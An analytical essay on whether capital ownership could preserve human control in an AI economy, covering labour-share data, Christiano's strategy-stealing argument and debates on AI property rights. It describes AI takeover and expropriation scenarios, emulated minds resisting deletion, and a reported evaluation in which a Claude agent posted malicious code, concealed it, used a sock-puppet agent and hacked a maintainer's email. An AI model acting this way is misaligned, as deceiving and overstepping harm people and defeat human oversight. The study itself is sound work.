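# Whether humans can hold a stable share of control by owning capital in an AI economy

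## What owning capital means when machines do the work

Owning capital is one way people might keep an income, and a say in how the world uses its resources, after artificial intelligence (AI) takes over most work. Most people today live mainly on what they or their families earn by working. Work also gives them leverage, because employers and governments need it and workers can withhold it. If AI systems and robots could do every job as well and as cheaply as a person, people could lose both the income and the leverage. But someone who owned shares in the companies that run the machines would still have a claim on what the machines produce. In the strongest version of this idea, human wealth grows as fast as the economy, so humans keep the same share of influence. Whether that could work depends partly on what ownership gives the owner.

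### Wages, profits and the capital share

Capital means everything productive other than human labour: machines, chips, buildings, land, software, and the company shares through which people usually own such things. A barber's work is labour, and the chair and scissors are capital. A country's income is divided into labour income (wages, salaries and benefits) and capital income (the profits, dividends, interest and rent that owners receive). Economists call the fraction that goes to owners the capital share. In a country that earns $100 billion a year and pays $65 billion of it to workers, the capital share is 35 percent.

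*Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality under advanced AI, puts capital's historical share of income in rich countries at 20 to 40 percent. It uses the example of hammers to explain why that share did not keep rising as the capital stock grew. A third hammer adds little to what two hands can do. As owners add more capital per worker, each additional unit earns less, while better-equipped workers become more valuable and their wages rise. An owner who buys another machine raises her own income but slightly lowers what everyone else's machines earn.

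How strongly this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labour when wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht (2026) gives the example of firms with an elasticity of 2, which respond to a 10 percent rise in relative wages by using 20 percent more equipment relative to labour.

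As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If capital per worker doubles in the country with the 35 percent capital share and the elasticity is one half, each unit of capital earns a quarter of what it did before relative to wages, and the capital share drops to about 21 percent. If the elasticity is 2, those relative earnings fall by only about 30 percent, and the capital share rises to 43 percent. Nine more doublings at the same elasticity would raise the share to about 95 percent.

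Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robust evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past, at least in the United States. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate ever further unless governments redistribute it. Because of this evidence, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but they also think he will probably be right about the future.

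### Why full automation would raise the capital share

Full automation means that AI and robots can do all work as well and as cheaply as people. Machines then no longer need people to operate them, because a new robot can do that and also help build the next robot. Even the millionth robot is therefore still useful, and capital can keep accumulating without its earnings collapsing. According to Trammell and Patel, the share of income that goes to the robots' owners then climbs towards 100 percent.

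Wages need not fall for this to happen. If workers in the example still earned $65 billion while capital income grew to $6,435 billion, the labour share would be 1 percent. Trammell and Patel accept that people might keep working, even for very high wages. They claim only that producing the things people value would no longer require human work.

Albrecht accepts that the capital share could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. It might stop at 60 or 70 percent, in which case the economy would be transformed but work would still matter. He argues that the share could reach 100 percent only if machines and people became perfectly interchangeable, with no task left in which people had even a comparative advantage, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour. Limitless growth is a demanding condition because, however much capital had accumulated, the return on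 new capital would always have to stay above depreciation plus whatever savers require for waiting, which he puts at perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year.

That condition could fail because land is scarce or because technical progress makes last year's chips obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, depreciate by 30 percent a year, compared with an older rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. By Albrecht's figures, an investor would need to earn 33 to 35 percent a year on such chips to justify buying more.

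This seems a good objection to anyone who expects the capital share to jump to 100 percent as soon as AI becomes very capable. It has less force in the case of full automation, since that term means something very close to perfect interchangeability. And if land became the bottleneck, the rent would go to landowners, who are owners of capital too.

The American labour share is already falling, though the decline began before modern AI. In the series charted by Phillips (*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), it peaked at 66.2 percent of nonfarm business income at the end of 1960. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, its lowest level (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The remaining 47.2 percent overstates what owners can spend, because it includes the cost of replacing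 worn-out equipment.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he listed technology among the possible causes, along with the dominance of fewer companies in many industries and workers' weaker bargaining power. The figures are consistent with the start of a shift from labour to capital, but we cannot tell from them whether AI is causing it.

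### What an owner has

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the Harvard economist Richard Freeman imagines a robot that can do your job and earn what you earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income and have your time free. If somebody else owns it, they collect that income and you have to look for other work, probably at lower pay. Freeman concludes that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them.

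His example is about income, but ownership can also bring control. An income right is an owner's claim to an asset's profits. A control right is the power to decide how to use the asset, or to replace whoever decides. A farmer who works her own field has both rights.

Shareholders may have a right to income without any control over the company. Suppose a woman holds a fifth of the shares in a robot maker, all of them non-voting. She receives a fifth of every dividend, but she cannot elect or dismiss a director. If the board switches from making care robots to making weapons, she can only sell her shares or accept it. The founder, who holds a tenth of the shares but all of the votes, receives half as much money as she does and controls the company.

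The woman is a passive owner, meaning she draws income from her capital but neither works nor manages. Many people are already passive owners through pension funds and savings. Full automation would probably make nearly every owner passive, because AI systems would do all the work, including management.

AI systems today are property and cannot own anything, but a system can decide how wealth is used without owning it. People can let an AI run their factory or portfolio without losing control if the AI is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the people it works for want. If it instead steers the wealth towards ends that its human owners do not share, the wealth is AI-controlled, even though the humans still legally own it.

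### Being richer, owning a share and having control

A person can grow much richer while her share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose she has $100,000 in an economy whose total wealth is $100 million, so she owns a thousandth of it. If her wealth grows tenfold, to $1 million, while total wealth grows a hundredfold, to $10 billion, her share falls to one ten-thousandth, a tenth of what it was.

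The tenfold gain matters more than her share if she wants food, medicine or a comfortable house. If machines make such things cheaply, she may live better than anyone does now. Her share matters more when people bid against each other for something that nobody can make more of. Trammell and Patel give the example of the world's most beautiful beach, whose price quadrillionaires might bid up.

Political influence depends partly on how wealthy a person is relative to others. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth of citizens provide most political donations, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. A donor whose fortune has grown tenfold gains little influence if rival donors' fortunes have grown a hundredfold.

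The same arithmetic applies to humanity as a whole. The human share of wealth, written s, is the fraction of all wealth to which humans hold legal title:

s = wealth with human title ÷ all wealth

AI systems cannot hold title, so s, the share of capital that humans own, is in effect 100 percent today. The human share of control is the fraction of decisions about how resources are used that follows what humans want. If humans held title to everything but AI managers steered 30 percent of it towards purposes of their own, s would still be 100 percent, but the human share of control would be nearer 70. The human share of control could also exceed s, because voters can use laws and taxes to decide what happens to property that none of them owns.

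So people might live well on capital income while their share of wealth shrinks. Even if their share holds steady, AI systems might make the important decisions.

### Who owns capital today

Wealth is far more concentrated than income. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of the world's population own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2 percent. The top tenth by income receive 53 percent of all income and the bottom half receive 8 percent, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. Average income in the top tenth is therefore about 33 times that in the bottom half, while average wealth is nearly 190 times as high.

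In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of U.S. households held 32.5 percent of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989 (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, the next 40 percent held 28.8 percent, and the bottom half held 2.3 percent. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

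Company shares give a more direct claim on automated production than a family home does, and their ownership is even more concentrated. According to Beren, the top 1 percent hold about 51 percent of shares and funds. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's share at 1.1 percent in early 2026. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel regard a cheap house as about the worst kind of capital to hold in an automated economy, because it contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy.

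If the capital share of income rose to 100 percent and nothing was redistributed, incomes would become as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the American figure as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They calculate that the income figure would rise to about 0.75 even if everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

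Barr was less definite about where the gains would go. He suggested, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026), that enough competition among AI companies could make the technology a cheap commodity whose benefits spread widely, much as the internet's did. Otherwise, the gains could flow increasingly to the owners of a few winning firms.

The median American household had $215,000 in wealth in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, according to EconoTimes. At a return of 5 percent, that would yield $10,750 a year, which is not enough to live on, and much of the wealth is probably in the family's home. Returns might be far higher in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times above 5 percent, and at 30 percent the same sum, if all of it were invested, would yield $64,500 a year. A quarter of Americans have nothing to invest and would earn nothing at any rate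 of return.

The human share of wealth also doesn't depend on which humans hold it. It would be 100 percent whether every household owned the same amount or one family owned everything. According to the World Inequality Lab, fewer than 60,000 people now own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity, and their share of the world's wealth has grown from almost 4 percent in 1995 to over 6 percent. If fortunes like theirs grew as fast as an AI economy and other people's savings did not, the human share might fall only a little while most humans owned a shrinking part of it.

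## The argument that owners keep a fixed share

In its strongest form, the case for relying on ownership is that people could stop working, leave AI systems to run the economy, and still decide as much about the use of the world's resources as they do now. The argument has four premises:

1. Humans start with nearly all of the world's capital.
2. Everyone who could take that capital, including AI systems, respects the owners' titles.
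3. Title gives the owners control of the capital as well as income from it.
4. Human wealth grows as fast as all other wealth.

If all four hold, the human share of control stays fixed. Suppose humans own and control 99 units of wealth, and AI systems with goals of their own control 1 unit. If both holdings double ten times, the humans have 101,376 units and the AI systems have 1,024, so the human share is still 99 percent. The share stays the same after any number of doublings because both holdings grow by the same factor.

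The result is sensitive to the fourth premise. If the AI-controlled unit doubled twenty times while human wealth doubled ten times, the human share would fall to about 9 percent, even though people would be 1,024 times as rich as they were at the start.

One argument for equal growth comes from a debate about inequality among people. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a version from the blog No Set Gauge, which assumes that humanity survives the arrival of very powerful AI. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead through a job or a business. Everyone has access to about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same rate of return and today's fortunes keep their proportions. The concern in the blog is that this would make inequality permanent. The same reasoning implies that humans as a whole would keep a fixed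 share, but only if AI systems that invest for their own ends earn no higher return than those that invest for people, and reinvest no larger a fraction of their earnings.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge often hears a version of the argument in which humans become rentiers, who contribute little or nothing to production but collect most of the surplus because they own the capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he accepts that this could happen and says it may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't expect it by default. Landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries.

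A reader of the essay replied that owners this time might have managers and workers fully devoted to enriching them, which the aristocrats lacked. If engineers can make AI that is both aligned and as capable as any other AI, people who own a given percentage of the capital will also have that percentage of the managers and workers. The reader thought humans would then probably keep most of the capital, barring violence. On this view, premises 3 and 4 both depend on alignment. An aligned manager uses the capital as its owners want, and if it is also as capable as its rivals, it should earn as much as they do.

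### A comfortable retirement

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for relying on property rights in 2009, though he promised less than a fixed share. He thought that both his students and the experts at a workshop he attended had missed what mattered most. When he asked his students what sort of future robots they would want, most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. The experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

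Hanson compared choosing what kind of robots to have with choosing a country to emigrate to. A sensible emigrant would want a place where she could prosper and where the law protected her from theft. She would not look for a country full of short, sickly people, or choose one by its citizens' answers to a survey about values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson argued, people should likewise want robots that are productive partners and keep the peace.

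Once robots are far more capable than humans, humans are like retirees choosing a country. They have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. The humans' "retirement income" should then buy them a comfortable place in that world, if not a central one.

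This argument needs the second premise but not the fourth. A couple who retire abroad can live well even if the country's economy grows much faster than their savings and they have almost no say in what it builds, and Hanson never suggested otherwise.

His readers asked him where the law-abiding robots would come from. One pointed out that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values as well. Another asked about robots that want to turn everything into paperclips, and added that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating. This reader thought Hanson's law would hold only if robots were numerous and competed with each other. These objections seem fair, because somebody has to build respect for property into the robots or enforce it against them.

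The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion after a conversation with Hanson. In *What the Future Holds*, he predicts that wages will fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, because intelligent machines will be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Robots will have to live on those wages, but he expects humans to consume far more because they will also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

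Caplan's slogan is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon thought that more people generally made everyone better off, while Thomas Malthus argued that population growth pushes living standards down to subsistence. Caplan adds that if robots have no mental states, they will not really consume their wages, and the future looks extremely bright.

Caplan makes no claim about shares, but his prediction would give some support to the fourth premise. Robots that earn only enough to cover their running costs could not build up fortunes by saving. But this matters only if they have no source of wealth besides wages, and an AI that manages a company may have others.

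### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, addressed the fixed share more directly in 2019. He imagined a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. He suggested that one might then hope for at least 99 percent of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes, on average across possible outcomes.

That hope depends on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money and computers but not with a continent covered in paperclip factories. An AI that wants only paperclips can start building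 the factories at once, but humans need flexible resources because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory proof about symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano imagined an aligned AI using the same procedure that the unaligned AI used to find its plan, so it would not have to watch its rival and imitate it.

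He thought the assumption most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI can make money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the money into a different account. Other strategies depend on who uses them. People with common values can gain by working mainly with those who share them, which favours the majority because someone with unusual values cannot do the same. But a parliament with obscure rules might favour one set of values in a way that no opponent could copy without first changing the rules.

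### Taylor's symmetry argument

The step from equal strategies to proportional shares comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total, so their shares always add up to 1. Here the total could be all influence over the future. Each player chooses an action, and the shares depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

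Suppose such a game has 100 players, of whom an AI controls 20 and humans control 80. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The AI adopts some method of choosing actions for its 20 players, perhaps with an element of chance.
2. The humans divide into four groups of 20, and each group independently uses the AI's method.
3. Five groups of the same size are now playing in the same way. Since the game is symmetric, each group can expect the same share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.
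4. Five equal shares of 1 are one-fifth each, so the humans can expect four-fifths.

If 99 human players face one AI player, each human can copy the AI's strategy, so all 100 players expect 1 percent each and the humans together expect 99 percent. In general, if k is a whole number greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. If the coalition doesn't divide evenly into groups, the leftover players can do anything, and whatever they get adds to the coalition's share.

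An expected share is an average, so a 99 percent chance of controlling everything and a 1 percent chance of controlling nothing would also satisfy the theorem. People who hoped for a stable share might not accept that gamble.

The guarantee is also weaker for smaller majorities. Coalitions with 60 percent of the players can be sure of only half the total, and in some games half is all they can get. In one such game, each of five players picks red or blue, everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour split the money. A team of two can pick one of each colour. If the other three all pick blue, they lose $3 between them. They do best if one of them picks a different colour from the other two, but they still lose 50 cents between them. If every player had started with a dollar, the team of three would end up with $2.50 of the $5.

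The theorem gives no guarantee to a group whose share is below half. Taylor also describes a game in which players share the prize only if they choose the same number as the majority. A majority can secretly agree on a random number between 1 and 1,000, leaving an outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it. So if humans became the smaller side, symmetry alone would not guarantee them even a proportional share.

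Taylor points out a more practical difficulty, which is that humans can't copy a strategy without knowing something about it. The best way to gain resources depends on one's situation, so a company with a mine and a company with a patent can't usefully make the same moves. Humans would have to copy how the AI turns its situation into a plan, and Taylor does not know how to identify that in another agent's behaviour.

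The theorem is sound, but it assumes symmetry, which is most of what the fixed-share argument needs to show. Humans and a far more capable AI would not be interchangeable players. They would come close only if humans had equally capable AI systems that actually worked for them.

### Where copying fails

Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but he thought it a good enough approximation to act on, provided people also studied how it could fail. It gave AI safety research an easier goal, because aligned AI would only have to let humans compete on equal terms with unaligned AI, not outperform it. He also noted that a large human majority could stop the minority from doing harm, as well as copying its strategies.

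He listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and put misalignment first. If people can build very capable AI but can't align it, building it is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's.

Several of the other failures involve threats or risks that humans could not match. An AI might threaten to release an engineered plague that would not hurt it, though Christiano noted that machines also depend on fragile infrastructure. A group with 1 percent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it got half. Agents who don't care whether the world survives can also use productive but dangerous technologies that more cautious agents avoid.

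Other items concern what humans want. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by manipulating the owner. Some values may be easier to talk people into than others, values drift from one generation to the next, and institutions can pursue agendas that none of their members would choose. AIs with simple, explicit goals may agree on a joint plan more easily than humans do. Humans may also spend resources on the present that an AI would invest. He did not see the remaining item, the possibility that many civilisations like ours exist in simulations, as an obvious threat to the assumption.

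One reader found this list good evidence that the assumption is mostly false. Another agreed that humans would probably keep 99 percent if they had solved alignment, controlled 99 percent of resources and were not fighting each other, but was unsure how they would get into that position.

A third reader told a story about two gunfighters in which the slower one expects a tie because he can copy the faster one's strategy. The strategy is to shoot first, so he dies before he can use it. Someone answered that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist from the start. This is correct, but such a strategy gives little protection if the other side can hide its preparations and strike once. The first reader thought even a quarter of a percent of the world's resources might be enough to win that way.

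The objection most relevant to control came from a reader who asked what happens if an owner fails to realise that some kind of resource is valuable. Christiano answered that if she expected other agents' resources to prove more useful than the ones her AI was gathering, an AI that served her well would do what those agents were doing. The reader replied that a person playing chess against a far stronger machine may see that it is taking better positions, yet be able to keep up only by letting a machine of her own choose every move. Letting an AI make all her decisions may protect an owner's wealth. But if she can keep her share only by handing over decisions she doesn't understand, her control depends on the AI's goals continuing to match hers.

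Christiano now thinks there is a serious risk that AI systems will not. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by takeover Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

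*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example from the lectures in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task in a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, used a second agent posing as a user to argue its case, and hacked the maintainer's email. An aligned AI could copy that strategy only if its owners were willing to have it lie and break into accounts.

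The 2019 argument is therefore of little use for estimating how likely people are to keep control. It describes what might happen if most powerful AI systems were aligned, and Christiano's recent warnings are largely about the danger that they won't be.

### Whether a smaller share would be bad

Even if the argument is wrong, people might grow richer while their share of wealth and control shrinks gradually and peacefully. Millidge thinks this could bring almost everyone great abundance. He compares it to the position of an aristocrat's descendant who has a country house and modern medicine, and who probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He still wants to prevent it, because humanity would have given up control over the long-term future.

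One commenter on his essay agreed that humans would probably lose their dominance but denied that this had to be bad. The commenter argued that people strongly loyal to the human species would dislike the prospect, but that from a more cosmopolitan view, sophisticated AIs could deserve to inherit the future just as human children do. Aristocrats might have kept power for a few more decades by blocking industrialisation, but many gained from it individually, and some became industrialists. People today could likewise accept AIs as fellow persons, or even join them by uploading their minds to computers. The commenter admitted that this view was extremely unpopular but expected it to become less so.

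The AI researcher Matthew Barnett seems to have moved towards a similar position. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit writes that Barnett once treated such an outcome as very bad, even though it could come about with nearly perfect alignment and no deception, but later treated it as inevitable and good, and as something that should come sooner. Kulveit admits to having missed much of what Barnett wrote in between.

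One reply asked the commenter whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether the replier could have all the commenter's belongings. People who change their values to favour whoever wins would approve of any outcome. Another reply agreed that the view would become more popular, though mostly among those who had taken over. Winners are usually glad they won and count themselves among those whose interests matter. It is much less certain that AIs would show the same concern for humans, especially if humans had shown little concern for their own position.

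The comparison with children is also open to doubt. Christiano wrote in 2019 that he was fairly relaxed about future generations having different values from his own, partly because his own values came from earlier generations that had each given way to the next. He found it much less clear when people should feel the same about AI.

How to judge a fixed human share depends a good deal on whether AIs have experiences. If they have none, like Caplan's toaster, handing them the future benefits only the humans who still get something out of it. If they do have experiences, Caplan's forecast looks much bleaker, with vast numbers of them living at subsistence while a small class of human owners collects the surplus. A fixed human share would then be good for the owners but not obviously fair.

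## Whether AIs able to seize human property would leave it alone

The second premise of the fixed-share argument is that everyone who could take the owners' capital respects their titles to it. Today courts and police stop most people who might try to take it. Once AI systems do nearly all work, they will probably also staff the courts, the police and the army, so if they ignored an owner's title, nobody else could enforce it. Whether the AIs would expropriate humans (take their property without full payment) would depend on what the AIs wanted and what they stood to lose.

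Aligned AIs would protect human property if their owners wanted them to. The harder case is AIs that have their own goals and enough power to take everything humans own. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that even these AIs might leave human property alone, because taking it would put their own property at risk. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

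### Why robbing idle owners might frighten everyone else

Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take it and split it. It would be illegal, but 49 states are enough to amend the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans would object because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that everyone else would wonder who was next. A restaurant owner who expects to lose her restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors today, so the 49 states would find less to buy with what they had taken.

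He calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that many agents settle on because each expects the others to. Drivers keep to one side of the road for the same reason. If property works this way, it could hold among AIs that care nothing for humans, because it doesn't depend on affection, shared values or a balance of force.

But an AI has a stake in the arrangement only if it owns something. Assadi therefore wants the law to let AIs earn wages, hold assets and make contracts once they have reasonably consistent goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose property rights for AIs, though by Assadi's account they expect AIs to keep hiring people. Assadi assumes that humans will do no useful work.

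In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argues that working AIs would have a reason not to rob idle humans. His example has weak AIs (A), middling AIs (B) and strong AIs (C), alongside humans who own land and company shares but do no work. If the AIs rob the humans, the A AIs will notice that they too will be useless one day, when newer models can do their jobs more cheaply. By then they will have savings, which will put them in the same position the humans were in. They therefore have a reason to oppose any rule that lets useful AIs rob owners who are no longer useful. The B AIs have the same reason, and so do the C AIs if they expect something better to come along.

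Even an AI that was sure of its own position might depend on workers or trading partners that weren't sure of theirs. They could stop working or demand higher pay if they thought their savings were in danger.

Robin Hanson had made a similar argument long before. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, published the day after his 2009 case for preferring law to values, replies to readers who kept asking about extermination. In it he quotes his own 1994 essay on what would happen if short people killed all the tall people one night. Blond people might be killed the next week, and nobody could tell where the killing would end. Hanson adds that such a plot is hard to organise, because victims who are well integrated into society hear about it early and can retaliate or suggest somebody else to rob. He sees no more reason for well-integrated robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate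 retirees.

### Whether the useless can be cut out

Filan doubted that Alaska was a good comparison, because Alaskans work, own guns and are much like other Americans. Property rights are valuable because they help productive agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest, and AIs could get both benefits without extending those rights to humans who produce nothing. The AIs could adopt a rule that whoever does useful work keeps their property, which would protect the A AIs for as long as they worked.

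Assadi answered that AIs wouldn't work forever. Filan then suggested that they might, because AIs, unlike humans, may be upgradable. Engineers can record how they trained an AI, look inside it and design it to accept improvements, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be updated. Progress might also end eventually, and the AIs that existed then would never become obsolete.

Assadi asked why engineers couldn't keep upgrading humans too. He also thought an AI could become obsolete even after technical progress ended, because fashions could change and the AIs best at making one toy might not be the best at making the next, though he admitted this was very speculative. Filan found it plausible that AI would keep improving for some time after humans became obsolete.

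The two also disagreed about what the strongest AIs could do without the rest. Suppose AIs that will never become obsolete do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. If the strong AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike. But the strong AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, which Americans couldn't do with Alaska. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first. He added that small models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to build them again. Both thought it was an open question whether owners could protect valuable computers against sabotage.

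How people treat animals suggests, though only weakly, that expecting to be overtaken doesn't make agents treat weaker beings better. By Assadi's logic, people who already expect AIs to surpass humans have a reason to establish a norm that the strong spare the weak. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most still eat meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian, but he also pointed out that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, and that animals don't respect each other's lives, so there is no mutual norm for humans to join.

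### What obsolete workers might do

Expecting to become obsolete could make an AI more likely to attack property. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange on this between Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman. They discussed ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. In Hanson's scenario, companies copy the most productive ems until wages fall close to the cost of running one. Ems rent the hardware they run on, and the owners evict those that can't pay.

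Shulman imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all trained in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which for them means death. Shulman asked whether they would accept this or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. They would have many potential allies, since most other ems would expect the same fate. He noted that the capacity for violence often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership.

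He concluded that the owners would probably lose their capital unless they could make ems obedient enough to accept their own destruction. But anyone with that much control over ems could also use them to take over the world.

Hanson disagreed with both parts. He argued that poor societies have often accepted slavery, starvation, vast inequality and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that most of these societies were not totalitarian. Owners could also install devices that disabled hardware due for repossession, or bring in new models slowly so that the obsolete ones wouldn't all rebel at once. They might have to promise retired ems a cheap, slow life in virtual reality. Shulman agreed that such methods could work but thought this confirmed that Hanson's scenario required powerful means of control. Hanson answered that repossessing bodies and checking work histories were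 nowhere near enough to produce a world dictatorship.

The only difference between Alice's position and the A AIs' is that the A AIs have savings, which gives them a reason to defend property, while Alice has a reason to attack it. If competition keeps AI wages close to running costs, as Hanson and Caplan predicted, most AIs will be more like Alice.

Assadi hopes that a right to wages would also encourage companies to solve alignment, because a company could recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to hand over their pay. But AIs that handed over all of it would have no savings. Filan objected that a company able to build such AIs could presumably get them to do whatever else it wanted, leaving little need for property rights. Assadi expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, so a society might rely on alignment at first and on property rights later.

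By then, though, the AIs would need to own a good deal of property. Assadi expects AIs to control most property, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. His defence of human titles works best once AIs are rich, so it is hard to combine with a fixed human share.

### Other rules the AIs could settle on

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the current property system if they could easily move to one that suited them better. He considers three alternatives and thinks each unlikely.

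In one scenario, a single AI owns everything. An AI stronger than everyone else combined wouldn't need anybody's investment or have to worry about precedent, and Assadi admits that property rights wouldn't protect anyone from it. He thinks such an AI could arise only if AIs improved their own software extremely fast. Whether they could depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, the process slows down.

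Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. But that research also had a growing supply of chips and data. In a sudden burst of self-improvement, the number of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate their own data, so he puts the chance of such a burst at 5 to 10 percent. He expects a long period in which AIs are better than people at some jobs and worse at others, and therefore have to live within human law. In January 2026, his examples of what AIs did badly included booking flights and replacing junior programmers. Those examples have dated quickly, and the period may be shorter than he thought.

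Alternatively, only AIs with superhuman coordination might keep their property, and they might agree with each other so easily that they had no use for a system that included humans. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they can't verify each other's strength or bind their future selves. Sharing code wouldn't solve this, since neural networks are hard to interpret even for the AIs that run on them. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

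He also argues that large differences in sophistication rarely lead to robbery. Amazon has legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But a government stronger than either of them protects the seller, so the example is less reassuring than it would be if Amazon also ran the police.

The remaining alternative is that AIs keep their property and humans lose theirs. Assadi asks why the split would be between AIs and humans rather than between mixed groups of both. Most ways of dividing the world into groups have never led to war. He thinks the surest way to turn AIs against humans as a group would be to deny AIs rights. He compares this to slavery and cites the massacre of the French in Haiti in 1804.

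This last reply seems the weakest. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace agrees that a successful robbery makes later ones more likely, and that fear of this can protect a minority. But she thinks the fear depends on there being no obvious place to stop. If a sharp boundary separates the victims from everyone else, the robbers can treat the case as special. A sharp boundary also makes a plot easier to organise, because each robber can guess which side the others will take without the risk of asking them.

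The boundary between humans and AIs is about as sharp as any could be. AIs run on chips, can copy themselves, and currently can't legally own property. Grace suggests blurring the boundary with many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, all under the same law. Assadi's proposal would help narrow the legal difference, but AIs would still do all the work.

### Whether alignment would preserve titles

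Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the idea that shares in AI companies will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while somebody powerful enforces them. He points to the Aztecs, who were rich but lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish.

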